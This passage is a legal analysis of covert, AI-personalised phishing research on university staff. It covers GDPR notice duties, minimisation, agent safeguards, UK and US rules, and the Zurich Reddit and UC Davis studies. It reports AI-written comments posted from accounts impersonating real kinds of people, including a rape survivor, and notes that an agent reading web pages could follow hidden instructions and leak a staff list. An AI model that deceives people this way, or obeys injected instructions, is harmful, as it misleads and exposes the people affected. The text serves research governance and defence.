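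As with a request for consent, the university need not say when it will send the lure, provided it says what the answers are for. The EDPB also allows layered notices. In its example, interviewers explain the central points aloud and leave the details to a website. A team could not use this to mention the phishing only in the second layer, because the purpose is one of the central points.

The staff address list may also fall under Article 13. If the personnel office collected names and contact details from staff when it hired them, the university must tell staff before it reuses the data for research. The EDPB says this notice should come early enough for people to consider the effect on them, and to object where they have that right. The university must therefore announce that it will use the address list, even if it uses the web pages covertly. An outside research institute that copied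 the addresses from the public directory would fall under Article 14 instead.

### A click on a lure

A judgment about ticket inspectors suggests that click data come from the employee rather than the mailing platform, even though the employee doesn't fill in a form.

Stockholm's public transport company, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik, gave its inspectors body cameras that recorded throughout their shifts and overwrote the footage after a short time unless an inspector saved it. The Swedish data-protection authority fined the company 16 million kronor, including 4 million for telling passengers too little. The company argued that it had collected the data indirectly, so the more flexible rules of Article 14 applied instead of Article 13. An appeal court agreed that Article 13 did not apply and annulled the fine. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice which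 article applied.

On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU chose Article 13. Its press release, *GDPR* (2025), explains that data obtained by observing someone are collected directly from that person, even if they do not knowingly provide anything or take any particular action. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the judges were concerned that applying Article 14 could allow hidden surveillance, because the company would not have to inform people immediately.

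The Court of Justice of the EU's ruling in *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2026) mentions only body cameras worn by ticket inspectors on public transport. Extending it to phishing is an inference, but a strong one. The Court's reasoning depends on where the data come from, and click data come only from the recipient, whose click the university records through a server it controls or pays for. A lawyer for the university could object that a camera operator stands in front of the passenger, while nobody meets the recipient of a phishing email, but a click log is at least as hidden as a camera.

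If Article 13 applies to a click that the team can link to a name, the team must give notice immediately. For cameras recording passengers, the Court accepted a layered approach in which a warning sign gives the most important information and passengers can easily find the rest elsewhere. The closest equivalent is a landing page that immediately shows who ran the test, why, and where to read more. However, people can see a warning sign before the camera records them, whereas the landing page appears as the server logs their visit. People whom the log lists as not having clicked get no notice from the page.

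An immediate explanation can also spoil the results, because the first person to see it may tell other participants about the test. The team can reduce this risk by sending all the lures within about an hour. A better option is to count clicks only by group, which leaves much less personal data to explain, though the server may still briefly handle an IP address.

The table shows where each item in the experiment belongs.

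| Item | Where it comes from | Rule | When the university must tell people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address from the personnel office | The employee, for another purpose | Article 13 | Before the team reuses it |
| Scraped web page | A website | Article 14 | Normally with the lure at the latest, but after the test if the research exception applies |
| Inferred trait | The model's own analysis | Article 14 | As for a scraped page |
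| Questionnaire answer | The volunteer | Article 13 | When the volunteer answers |
| Click linked to a name | The recipient's behaviour | Probably Article 13 | Immediately |

An inferred trait falls under Article 14 even if the model drew it from a volunteer's own answers. The EDPB applies Article 14 to all new personal data generated during research, such as a psychological condition that a researcher diagnoses from information a participant provided. If a volunteer writes that he spends his weekends climbing, the university must explain immediately why it wants that answer, but if the model deduces that he takes risks, the university may be able to wait before telling him about the deduction. The delay helps little once he knows that his answers will go into a lure.

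### From announcement to debriefing

The following timetable would let the university keep the test date secret while giving staff most of the information early. It assumes the team has a lawful basis other than consent and an ethics committee has approved the plan.

| Time | What the university does | What this achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before | Emails all staff that it researches phishing, that it may use their addresses and public work pages, and how they can opt out. Publishes the details on a web page. | Covers reuse of the address list and provides the public information. |
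| Day 1 | Starts the search, leaving out anyone who opted out. | Starts the one-month period under Article 14. |
| Day 15 | Sends all lures within a short time. | Limits how far a warning can spread. |
| Day 17 | Stops counting clicks and keeps only group totals. | Removes any link between a person and a click. |
| Day 18 | Writes individually to everyone it searched for, with the full notice. | Ends the silence as soon as it is no longer necessary. |
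| Days 18 to 46 | Shows people their profiles on request, and handles objections and requests for erasure. | Gives people four weeks to use their rights. |
| Day 47 | Deletes the profiles, saved pages and copied address list. | Ends storage when its purpose ends. |

The email to all staff can also tell them about their right to object. Under Article 21, the controller must explicitly draw people's attention to this right, separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them. A lure cannot do this, but if the email does it three months earlier, the university does not have to argue that its exception from Article 14 covers this duty too.

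The debriefing must go to everyone, including staff who did not click and staff who received generic lures, because the agent looked up all of them. The message should name the types of pages the agent saved, the companies that received data and the people who read the lures, and tell recipients how to see their own profile.

The order of deletion affects what the team can tell people. If the team erases the address list first, it can't tell them anything. In discussing data that researchers plan to reuse, the EDPB warns that a controller which knowingly deletes contact details and then fails to inform people may breach the principle of transparency. If the team erases the profiles before the debriefing, it can only describe in general terms what it held. Maroni's solution was to rerun the search for those who asked, but a second search may find different pages. Keeping the original profiles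 for four weeks lets the team answer more accurately.

Someone may also ask about their data while the test is running. If the lecturer writes on day 10 to ask what data the university holds about her, the university normally has up to a month to answer but must not delay without reason. In this timetable, it could probably reply on day 18. Some countries allow a refusal if answering would seriously impair the research. The EDPB lists provisions in Denmark, Finland and Italy that limit people's rights for research. Without such a law, the university would have to either answer her truthfully during a longer test or break the rules.

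### What participants can demand afterwards

The lecturer can object under Article 21 if the university relied on a public task or on legitimate interests, but she has to give reasons relating to her own situation. She might not want anyone to compile details about her because she has had a stalker, or she might be related to one of the researchers, an example the EDPB gives. The university can't refuse her objection just because it is short or vague, but it can ask her to explain.

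The university may reject an objection if it needs the data for a research task in the public interest. A private body that relies on legitimate interests can use the same argument if its interest coincides with a public one. But using this particular person's data must be strictly necessary at the time she objects. A refusal seems unlikely to be convincing at any stage, because losing one employee out of 1,000 before the test would hardly matter, and the team no longer needs her profile afterwards.

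Under Article 17, she can ask the university to erase her data if it no longer needs them, if her objection succeeds, or if she withdraws the consent the processing relied on and no other legal basis applies. The university can refuse if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB considers such harm less likely when a study covers many people than when each person's data matter greatly to the result.

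Selective erasure requests could still distort a phishing study, because people who clicked have more reason to want their data erased. Suppose each group has 500 people, and 50 click on personalised lures and 20 on generic ones. The click rates are 10% and 4% of emails sent. If half of the clickers in each group then had their records erased, the rates would fall to about 5.3% and 2.0%, and the difference would shrink from 6 percentage points to about 3.2.

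The university could refuse the requests on this ground, but preventing the problem is simpler. If the team reduces the log to group totals before the debriefing, later requests will affect only the profiles, not the results. The team should explain this in the announcement, so that nobody expects to withdraw a click that is no longer linked to their name. It should also tell volunteers before they consent, since they may withdraw at any time.

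### The proposed research exception to Article 13

A reform under negotiation could close part of the gap between the two articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, including the GDPR. One change would add a research exception to Article 13, similar to the one in Article 14.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, keeps the exception but limits it to "further processing" by the same controller. It would apply where telling people is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the research. The controller would still have to protect people's interests by other means, including by making information public.

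This wording would help with the address list, because the university would be reusing data it had collected for personnel purposes. It would not help with clicks or with answers to a questionnaire written for the phishing study, because the team would be collecting both for the first time. A university that wanted to hide its purpose from volunteers would therefore gain nothing, and scraping data would still have an odd advantage over asking for it.

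A separate change in the June draft would relax Article 13 for simple, low-risk relationships, such as that between a craftsman and a client. The draft's explanatory text excludes employment and most dealings with public authorities, so the change would not help with an experiment on university staff.

The Council did not agree on the June draft. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that the item came off the agenda after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time. The governments reached a common position on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). SCL, a society for technology lawyers, and The Brussels Times both report that this position contains targeted exemptions for research. Neither lists the articles concerned, so it is unclear from their summaries whether the narrow exception to Article 13 is included.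 A team that hopes to use that exception should check Article 13 in the agreed text, Council document ST 14756/26, which is linked in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The European Parliament had no position on the plan when Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans' data to Big Tech* reported on it in late October. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had proposed on the GDPR and online privacy. On 27 November, Science Europe still described the negotiations between the Parliament and the Council as upcoming. The present Article 13 therefore applies to any experiment planned now.

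### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

One of the best-known cases of undisclosed AI personalisation in research involved online debate rather than phishing. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion for others to challenge and give an award to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary users.

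In one version of the experiment, a language model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their Reddit history, and another model tailored the argument to that profile. In their draft summary, the researchers reported that the tailored comments changed people's minds only slightly more often than untailored AI comments, although both did far better than the typical human comment.

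After they had finished collecting data, the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment. The moderators informed users in a public statement on 26 April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented and that some of the accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also said the researchers had moved from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission.

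In a statement defending the study, the researchers argued that people had to be unaware of the test for it to show how persuasive AI is in realistic conditions. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They apologised for the disruption.

The university told the moderators, who quoted its reply in their statement, that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, so preventing publication would be disproportionate. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. It later said that its ethics commission had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

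Swiss law applied first, though the GDPR can also apply to a foreign university that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. Under the EDPB's later draft, the researchers had a respectable case for not telling users beforehand, since a label saying "AI experiment" would have changed how people responded. The weaknesses were that the ethics review could not stop the study, the team left it to the moderators to tell the users, and the guesses about political orientation would have needed a justification under Article 9 of the GDPR.

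Posting histories would fall under Article 14 and so could qualify for the research exception. The replies and awards that users gave to the disguised accounts are less likely to qualify, because users produced them in direct exchanges with the researchers' accounts. The reasoning in the Stockholm case suggests that Article 13 would apply to these data and require immediate notice.

The moderators also disputed that the deception was necessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on posts from the same forum without posting anything there. The Zurich team could reply that a reader who rates an argument in a closed test is not the person whose opinion the argument is meant to change. That reply justifies testing people without their knowledge, but it does not explain why the team failed to tell each of them after posting the last comment.

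## How much an AI agent may collect, keep and pass on

Even with a lawful basis and a good reason to delay the notice, the university may not collect everything its agent can find. The GDPR's data minimisation rule, Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what the purpose requires. Data that are merely useful do not meet this standard, according to Foley & Lardner's summary of the final guidelines on legitimate interests. The controller should keep the amount of data, the number of people it covers and the length of time it is used to a minimum.

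The team can work out in advance how many people the agent needs to search for. If it expects click rates like those at the German university, about 10% for personalised lures and 4% for generic ones, it needs about 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Only about half of the German staff had any public information, so the agent might have to search for about 1,120 people to find 560 it can use. The 1,000 staff in the running example would give the team a chance of about 75%, so searching for all of them is easy to defend. A team at a university with 8,000 staff would need a further reason to search for them all.

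### Anonymous data first

For research, Article 89(1) adds an order of preference. The team must use anonymous data if they serve the purpose. Otherwise it should use pseudonymised data, and it may use directly identifiable data only where strictly necessary and proportionate. In its April draft, the EDPB applies this order whatever the lawful basis and expects researchers to decide which type of data to use when they write the research plan.

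How much personal data an AI agent may collect, keep and pass on can differ from one step to the next. The team needs a name and an address to send a lure, but to compare two click rates it needs only four numbers: how many people received each kind of lure and how many clicked. Needing names to send the lures does not justify keeping them for the comparison.

Removing names is rarely enough to make data anonymous. *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain*, a note by the law firm Hunton, summarises three tests from the EDPB's July draft on anonymisation. No record may contain a combination of attributes unique to one person, nobody may have a realistic way to link a record to another about the same person, and nobody may be able to draw a specific, meaningful inference from the data. Data that fail a test need further assessment. Even without her name, the lecturer's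 profile would fail the first test if only one person at the university studies peat drainage. Group totals can also fail. If a department has three employees and the report shows that three of them clicked, readers can tell who they are.

Details about an invented target are not normally personal data, although a persona modelled closely on a real employee may be. So if the research question can be answered using invented people, the university is not allowed to use real profiles. Its legal case for scraping therefore needs to include evidence that invented targets would not be enough.

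### Can researchers prove that they need real profiles?

A team could define its research question so that it needs real profiles. For example, a study of how people respond to scraped details about themselves can only use scraped details.

A hotel case suggests how to deal with this. The hotel used photographs of its guests to prevent fraud. According to PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest*, an article on decisions about legitimate interests, the photographs were not strictly necessary, because the hotel could have checked surnames and room numbers or asked for signatures. The decision assessed whether the hotel needed the photographs to prevent fraud, and the hotel would have won if it had been free to define its purpose as recognising guests' faces.

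A phishing team should likewise state its purpose as the decision it wants to inform, such as whether organisations should remove personal details from staff pages. It can then ask whether a substitute, such as testing volunteers instead of unsuspecting staff, would lead to a different decision. Suppose volunteers clicked on personalised lures twice as often as on generic ones, and for unsuspecting staff the ratio was two and a half. The advice would probably be the same, so volunteers would have been enough. But if volunteers had clicked on both kinds equally often, relying on them would have produced the wrong advice.

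Another kind of circularity is harder to avoid. The first team to compare the substitutes with unsuspecting targets can't show beforehand that the substitutes are inadequate, because that evidence would have to come from the experiment itself. But if a team could pass the necessity test just because nobody yet knows whether the substitutes are adequate, no team would ever fail it.

The team can get some of the evidence without scraping anything. It needs no experiment to know that invented people can't be used to measure click rates. Generic lures, which need no profiles, can help to show whether volunteers behave differently from other staff. The team could send the same generic lure to both groups. If the volunteers click much less often, they are more cautious, either because they were warned or because cautious people sign up. The team could also vary the delay between sign-up and lure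 to see whether the warning's effect fades. Both tests would give the assessment some evidence about volunteers, though neither shows how they differ in their response to personalisation.

A covert test with real profiles is much easier to defend if the evidence still leaves a serious gap, and it should start with the smallest group that could answer the question. The case gets weaker as results accumulate, because later teams can use volunteers and correct for a known difference. A repeat may still be necessary, for example because hospital staff might respond differently from academics. Science Europe wants the GDPR's proposed definition of scientific research to recognise reproducibility research. Even if legislators agree, a team repeating an experiment would still have to justify using each real profile.

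### Why an agent is harder to confine than a scraper

A fixed scraper opens a list of pages and copies the content from a specified part of each. The German team's software, for example, stopped after a set number of search results. An agent chooses its next step after reading each page, so a research team cannot know in advance which pages it will visit.

Suppose the agent opens the lecturer's university page. It follows a link to her research group and finds four colleagues listed with photographs. The running club's website shows her with her husband, and a search for him reveals his employer. Another result is about a dentist with the same name. The agent then finds that her contract ends in 2028 and infers that she worries about her job. Each step is a plausible way to learn more about her, but most of what the agent now holds is about other people or is a guess.

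*Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance from Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, warns that without controls, "deep research" agents, which can work through hundreds of websites by themselves, could compile exhaustive reports on individuals without a lawful basis. It also mentions the risks that agents may infer new categories of data and pick up third parties' details along the way. The guidance analyses these risks but does not measure how often they occur.

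The agent also passes on data while it searches. The AEPD points out that each call to an outside service is a partial output, which the user may never see. If the agent infers that the lecturer may be ill and searches for her name and the disease, it passes that guess about her health to the search company.

The EDPB's July draft on scraping contains the most detailed list of countermeasures, but it covers private organisations that train generative AI, so a team running a phishing experiment can use it only by analogy. Measures that follow from data minimisation and accuracy still apply, because those principles bind every controller. The draft's recommendation to replace real data with placeholders is unsuitable, because a model can learn language from text without names, but a personalised lure has to use the real person's details.

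### Limits on the search

The team should first list the permitted sources, such as the university's website and two publication databases. The EDPB recommends precise collection criteria and advises controllers to exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, for instance with a robots.txt file or a CAPTCHA. An agent might be able to get past such barriers, so the team should configure it to stop when it encounters one.

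The agent also needs stopping rules. The AEPD suggests a hard limit on the number of steps and "circuit breakers", which halt the agent when something unusual happens. The agent could stop as soon as it has filled the required fields, or after ten pages at most, and hand the task to a person if it finds two people with the same name. Software that blocks all but the permitted websites is a stronger control than instructing the model to stay on them, because the model may misinterpret or fail to follow the instruction.

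The agent may then copy only the fields on a fixed list. In one of the AEPD's examples, an organisation wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, but asking the organiser about that one person would collect less data. The phishing team can apply the same principle by extracting the lecturer's entry from a staff listing and discarding the rest. The EDPB also recommends filters that recognise data by their format, which would catch phone numbers and social security numbers that are not on the list of fields.

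The agent that searches should not be able to send emails. As a minimum security rule, the AEPD recommends that an agent do at most two of these three things at once: read untrusted material, access sensitive information and act without supervision. An agent that did all three could follow instructions hidden in a web page and forward the staff list to a stranger. Such a page can do much less damage if the agent receives one name at a time and can only fill in a form.

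### A full and a minimised profile

The table compares what an unrestricted agent might record about the lecturer with what a team testing only work-related details would keep.

| Field | Full profile | Minimised profile |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Full name, title and former surname | Title and surname |
| Email | Work address and two private addresses | Work address, in a separate file |
| Post | Lecturer in soil science, contract ends in 2028 | Lecturer in soil science |
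| Research | Twelve papers and their co-authors | One topic, peat drainage |
| Events | Every talk since 2019 and next month's travel dates | One past workshop |
| Colleagues | Four names with roles and photographs | Nothing |
| Family and home | Husband's name and employer, street, picture of the house | Nothing |
| Leisure | Charity run, finishing time and amount raised | Nothing |
| Inferred traits | Worried about her job, may have multiple sclerosis | Nothing |
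| Sources | Five complete web pages | The web address and date for each detail kept |
| Identity check | Nothing | The source page shows her work address |

The last row is longer in the minimised profile because accuracy sometimes requires an extra record. The former surname might help to find older papers, but the team can write the lure without it. If the team wanted to compare work details with leisure details, it could justify recording "takes part in ten-kilometre runs" for the people in the leisure group, but not for everyone.

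Minimisation limits what the experiment can show. A criminal would keep the full profile and might gain more from it than from the few work details the experiment uses. The team should therefore report its result as the gain from those details alone. But fixed fields also make the experiment easier to interpret. If one lure mentions a research topic and the next mentions a child's school, the team can't tell which kind of detail made the difference.

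### Checking, storing and deleting

The EDPB recommends reliable sources, a record of when the controller scraped each item, and spot checks of random samples. Spot checks may suffice for training data, but a phishing team should check every match, because one wrong match puts a stranger's details into a colleague's email. Maroni's system often made such errors. The team could accept a page only if it shows the target's work address, or both their full name and department. This will exclude some people with common names, and the team should report how many.

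Once somebody has checked the extracted details, the team can delete the full pages. It still has the web addresses and dates, so it can tell the lecturer at the debriefing where each detail came from.

According to the EDPB's April draft, the controller must set the storage period, or at least the criteria for it, before it starts processing the data. Researchers may keep personal data after a project ends if others need them to verify the results, for example during peer review. They may also keep data for later projects in a reasonably foreseeable area of research, but a general wish to keep data for future science is not enough.

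A phishing team could use the rule on verification to keep every profile until its paper appears, which may take a year or more. The AEPD also suggests keeping an agent's inputs, intermediate data and settings so that its decisions can be repeated. In this experiment, the inputs and intermediate data are the staff's personal details, so a complete audit trail would retain data the team promised to delete.

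A second researcher could resolve most of this conflict by checking the profiles and lures before they are deleted and recording the error rate. The team would then keep that error rate, the software, the list of fields, the number of pages opened and the group totals. Reviewers could examine the method and run it on invented pages, though they could no longer verify an individual lure. If a journal requires more, a trusted third party could hold the profiles and lures until the review ends.

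Click records need to be kept separate from participants' names. Group totals are best, but some questions, such as whether people click more often when a lure contains two personal details instead of one, require individual records. The EDPB suggests separating contact details from research data with internal firewalls, or letting a trusted third party manage the codes. The analyst would then see a code, the number of details and whether the person clicked, while another office held the list of names. These records would remain personal data as long as that list existed or anything else in them could identify a person. The EDPB warns researchers not to let participants believe that coded data are anonymous.

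### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to complete a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. This written analysis must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. The AEPD notes that using an agent does not automatically trigger this duty, because the risk depends on what the agent does.

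The staff experiment very probably requires a data protection impact assessment. The EU authorities' general guidelines from 2017 list nine warning signs, and two are enough in most cases. The experiment shows at least three, since it combines data from different sources, uses new technology and concerns employees, who are in a weak position relative to their employer.

The EDPB asks researchers to consider consequences beyond privacy, such as discrimination, stigmatisation and damage to reputation, including for family and friends. For the lecturer, the most serious risk may be that her head of department sees the profile or learns that she clicked, and remembers it when her contract comes up for renewal. The university can reduce this risk by keeping managers away from the data and promising in writing that nobody will use the results in decisions about staff. Her husband never worked for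 the university and will not receive the debriefing, which is a good reason to leave him out of the profile.

Because of the risk of theft, it is better to prepare the lures shortly before the test and delete them soon afterwards. If a high risk remains despite all measures, Article 36 requires the university to consult the data-protection authority before it starts.

The assessment is also the natural place for evidence on whether the experiment could use invented people or volunteers instead. If the team cannot explain there why these substitutes would fail, it should change the experiment before anyone runs a search.

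### Local and hosted models

If the university runs the model on its own machines, no AI company receives the profiles. All the other duties still apply, and the university has to secure the machines and clear their logs itself.

A company that hosts the model for the university normally acts as its processor, which requires a contract under Article 28 of the GDPR. The contract must bind the company to the university's instructions, to confidentiality and to adequate security. It must also regulate any subcontractors, allow audits, and require the company to delete or return the data when the service ends. A standard consumer account is unlikely to include all these terms, so a researcher should not paste staff profiles into one.

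Many software contracts let the provider use "aggregated or anonymised" customer data to improve its products. According to a commentary on Mondaq, such a clause may fail under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, because coded data that the university can trace to its staff are still not anonymous when the provider holds them. The same data could be anonymous for an independent recipient, which the commentary describes as odd. The final guidelines may differ, but until they are published, the university should have the clause removed.

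If the team deletes its profiles on day 47 but the provider keeps the submitted text for longer, the university has missed its own deadline. The AEPD recommends a "no log" policy, under which the model component records that a request arrived but not what it contained. It also suggests switching off the agent's long-term memory where the task does not need it. If memory stays on, details about the lecturer could reappear when the agent searches for her colleague.

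The team can also send the provider less personal data. The AEPD advises controllers to apply minimisation to each operation separately. The hosted model that writes the lure could receive the lecturer's research topic and a placeholder for her name, and the university's own software could then insert the name. This protects her only partly, because her topic may be enough to identify her, but it keeps her address out of the provider's systems.

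If the data leave the European Economic Area, the rules on international transfers in Chapter V of the GDPR also apply. Mondaq's *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines For Use Of Personal Data For Scientific Research* (2026) notes that working with research partners outside the area triggers both these rules and a duty to inform the people concerned. The university needs a valid ground for the transfer, such as a European Commission decision that the country offers adequate protection, or standard contractual clauses and an assessment of local law. Storing the data on a server in Frankfurt is not enough if the provider's engineers can open them from another continent. The AEPD tells controllers to redesign the agent or choose a different one if there are no adequate guarantees.

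Whether the university may use a hosted model depends partly on the research question. To find out how dangerous a particular commercial model is, the university has to use that model. But if it wants to know whether personal details raise click rates, and a local model writes good enough lures, it will struggle to justify sending the profiles to an outside company.

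## The same experiment under British, American and other laws

Outside the EU, what the team may do depends on whether the law covers public profiles at all, what permits their collection, whether people must be told, and what changes when the work counts as research. A British university would plan much the same experiment as a German one. For an American university, there might be no data-protection law that applies to the profiles it collects, and the main obstacle might be an ethics board whose rules concern the phishing email more than the search for personal information used to write it.

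### United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as the UK GDPR when it left the EU. Parliament has since amended it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose main provisions on research took effect on 5 February 2026. The ICO, the British data-protection regulator, confirms in its guidance *What are the research provisions?* that all the Act's changes to data-protection law are in force.

Public profiles are still personal data, so the team needs a lawful basis for using them. Most British universities count as public authorities, so a university in Leeds that wanted to profile its 1,000 staff would normally rely on a task in the public interest as its basis. The amended wording requires this to be the controller's own task, so a private company could not rely on the university's task.

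Companies have a new option called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes including preventing crime and requires no balancing against the interests of the people concerned. However, the processing must be necessary for that purpose, and an experiment that measures responses to imitation fraud does not itself prevent crime. Ordinary legitimate interests are a safer choice. Under the Act, network security may qualify as one, but the company must still do the balancing.

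The British definition of scientific research is broader than the EDPB's draft and covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. The government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* confirm that private funding makes no difference. The definition does not require publication, so an AI laboratory that tested its model carefully but kept the results to itself would have a better claim to research status in the UK than in the EU. Routine staff training would still be hard to describe as scientific.

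The UK's notice rules, like the EU's, are oddly more lenient on scraping data than on collecting it from people directly. For scraped pages, Article 14 waives notices that would probably spoil the research, as it does in the EU. Article 13 now has a research exception too, but only for data the controller is reusing, and only where telling people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A university that can email all its staff at once would struggle to show either, so it must still tell them that it will use the address list. The Article 13 exception does not cover notices that would spoil the research, though the EU Council's June draft would add an exception for them where data is reused.

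It is less clear in Britain whether Article 13 applies to clicks. The EU Court's ruling on the Stockholm body cameras came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but need not follow it.

Research status also brings restrictions. Under Article 84B, added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a team may process personal data for research only if it is collecting or anonymising them, or could not achieve the research purpose otherwise. Collection therefore does not have to meet the last condition, though data minimisation still limits what the agent may gather. The team must also have safeguards, which Article 84C treats as inadequate if the processing is likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. A lure about a relative's illness could easily fail that requirement.

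The safeguards are also not met if the purpose includes measures or decisions about a particular person. A university would be taking such a measure if it sent everyone who clicked the link to a remedial course. The lure itself is a harder case, because the team uses the lecturer's data to do something to her in particular. The only exemption is for approved medical research, which suggests that the ban could otherwise cover experimental treatment, and a personalised lure is a kind of treatment. The university can reply that it wants to learn about a group and decides nothing about her. That is probably the better reading, but the safeguards are compulsory, so the team should get legal advice before the search.

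British law is more helpful to the researchers if the lecturer writes on day 10 to ask what data the university holds about her. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets them withhold the answer to the extent that giving it would prevent or seriously impair the research, provided they have the required safeguards and the results do not identify her.

### Public information in California

The United States has no general federal law on personal data, but it has laws for particular sectors, and many states have their own privacy laws. California's Consumer Privacy Act is one of the strictest, but it mainly covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of $25 million, adjusted for inflation. It would normally cover a large AI laboratory that tested its model on Californians, but not a university running the staff experiment.

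The law excludes "publicly available" information, so most of the lecturer's profile would fall outside it even for that laboratory. The term covers government records and anything a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. It also covers information she gave to someone who then published it, unless she had restricted it to a specific audience. Her university page and her race time on the running club's website would both qualify. The exclusion also applies to sensitive facts, so if a friend mentioned her illness in a public post, the laboratory could argue that the law did not protect that information either.

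The definition was once much narrower. The original 2018 law excluded only government records, and voters added the broader categories in 2020, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435* (2026), an analysis for state legislators. The bill would have removed both the "reasonable belief" test and the category for information passed on by others. Supporters argued that people cannot realistically use confusing privacy settings to stop scraping. GovBuddy's legislation-tracker page *SB 435* (2026) records that a committee held the bill on 13 August, shortly before the session ended, so the broad definition remains.

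California's law still covers two parts of the experiment, the inferences about people and the record of their clicks. It counts inferences used to create a profile as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this includes inferences from public sources. The law therefore covers an inference such as "may have multiple sclerosis", even though it may not cover a public fact such as "takes part in ten-kilometre runs". It also defines collection to include observing someone's behaviour, which would include recording a click. A business must normally notify people at or before collection, so the laboratory would have the same difficulty as a European university if its click log named people.

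From 1 January 2027, California's right to deletion will extend to information a business obtained from others, such as details bought from a data broker, according to National Law Review's *California Closes the Third-Party Data Gap in the CCPA Right to Delete* (2026). It will not cover public pages, because those are not personal information. According to Mondaq's *California State Legislature Passes Package Of Privacy Bills As Session Concludes* (2026), the change keeps the existing exception for research. A covert team could not use that exception, because it requires the person's informed consent.

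### American ethics rules

A university with federal research money also has to follow the Common Rule, a policy on research with human subjects that many federal agencies share. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the rule's text in the government's online collection of regulations, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, which excludes ordinary staff training. The rule also doesn't cover a laboratory that pays for its own tests, unless an agency regulates them.

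The lecturer becomes a human subject if researchers obtain information by interacting with her, or if they use identifiable private information about her. Information is private if she could reasonably expect not to be observed, or if she gave it for a specific purpose and could expect it not to be made public. Information on open web pages generally isn't private in this sense. If a team compiled profiles of 1,000 lecturers from such pages, used them to write lures and showed the lures to paid raters, only the raters would be human subjects. Under the GDPR, the same team would owe duties to every lecturer.

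Sending even one lure changes this, because communication counts as interaction under the rule. The exemption for publicly available data would not spare the team a review, since it covers secondary use of information and not a new email. Another exemption, for brief and harmless "behavioral interventions", applies to deception only if people agree beforehand to be misled. An experiment on volunteers might qualify, depending on how the team records their responses, but one on unsuspecting staff would not.

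The ethics board, known in the US as an institutional review board (IRB), must then either require informed consent or waive it. It can waive consent only if it finds that the research involves no more than minimal risk, that the waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare, and that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. If the research uses identifiable private information, the board must also find that it could not practicably be done without the data in identifiable form. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine tests.

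A phishing team can argue that its staff receive real phishing all the time, so a harmless imitation adds little risk. This is persuasive for an email about a workshop, but much less so if the employer can see who clicked or if the lure exploits a bereavement. The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that the rules make no provision for deception above minimal risk, so the team cannot justify higher risk by promising more valuable results. The board also may not count the long-range effects of applying the findings, such as criminals copying a published method, as a risk of the research.

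The rule also requires the team to give people further information afterwards "whenever appropriate". Northeastern University's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023) says this is meant to require debriefing after deception. Pittsburgh allows an exception if debriefing would itself cause unreasonable harm without some benefit.

### The experiment at Davis

A master's thesis from the University of California, Davis, shows how such a board can approve covert phishing. Lin (2023), in *Testing Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Phishing Attacks based on Public Information*, scraped research databases to map co-authorship among 226 researchers. From this map, Lin selected six professors and 40 of their students at institutions across the United States. Each student received an AI-written email, apparently from a professor they knew, recommending a research paper.

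The board let Lin send these emails without warning the students. It also limited the study to professors in close contact with the research group, so the students came mostly from computer science and engineering. All six professors agreed to be impersonated. Lin kept only the clicks and access times, and planned to delete the subjects' data at the end.

After two weeks, Lin explained the experiment and asked for consent to keep using the results. Nine of the 40 students did not give it, so Lin left them out. Of the other 31, 15 (48%) clicked and 11 replied to the supposed professor. If none of the missing nine clicked, the click rate among all 40 was 37.5%, and if all of them did, it was 60%. People who had fallen for the email may have been especially reluctant to let Lin use their data. The study also had no group that received generic lures, so it cannot show how much personalisation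 contributed.

Asking for consent afterwards gave the students more control than the Common Rule requires after a waiver. But to do this, Lin had to keep each click linked to a person. A team that reduces its log to group totals before the debriefing has no individual results to ask about. The thesis is also unclear about which students were told what, because it describes debriefing those who clicked but counts 16 who did not click among those who consented.

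Under the GDPR, consent given after the experiment would not have justified the earlier scraping, so Lin would have needed another lawful basis. Lin would also have had to notify the 180 authors on the map who had no part in the experiment, unless an exception applied. Under the Common Rule, those authors were probably not human subjects, because Lin used their public professional records and did not contact them.

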